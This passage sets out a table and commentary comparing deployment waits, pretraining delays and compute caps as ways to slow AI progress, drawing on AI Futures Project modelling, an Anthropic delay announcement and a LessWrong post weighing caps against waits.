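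| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on capabilities compute | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

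The rows have different end points, so they are only roughly comparable. They are also not independent, since every estimate comes from the AI Futures Project or from people using its model. The waits have little effect in that model because research continues with the best AI model already in use, which Gould and Bostock say is only slightly behind. A cap, by contrast, reduces the compute available for agents and experiments whichever AI model the agents use.

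Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Amodei is open to limiting research compute but prefers to block the training or deployment of models that lack matching safeguards. Amodei argues that this gives developers an incentive to build safer technology, whereas a uniform cap would slow a careful company as much as a careless one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo 2026), posted under Lifland and Dean's LessWrong usernames, rates caps as about as good as waits before deployment, or slightly better. The post favours combining them if politics allows, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more lasting benefits.
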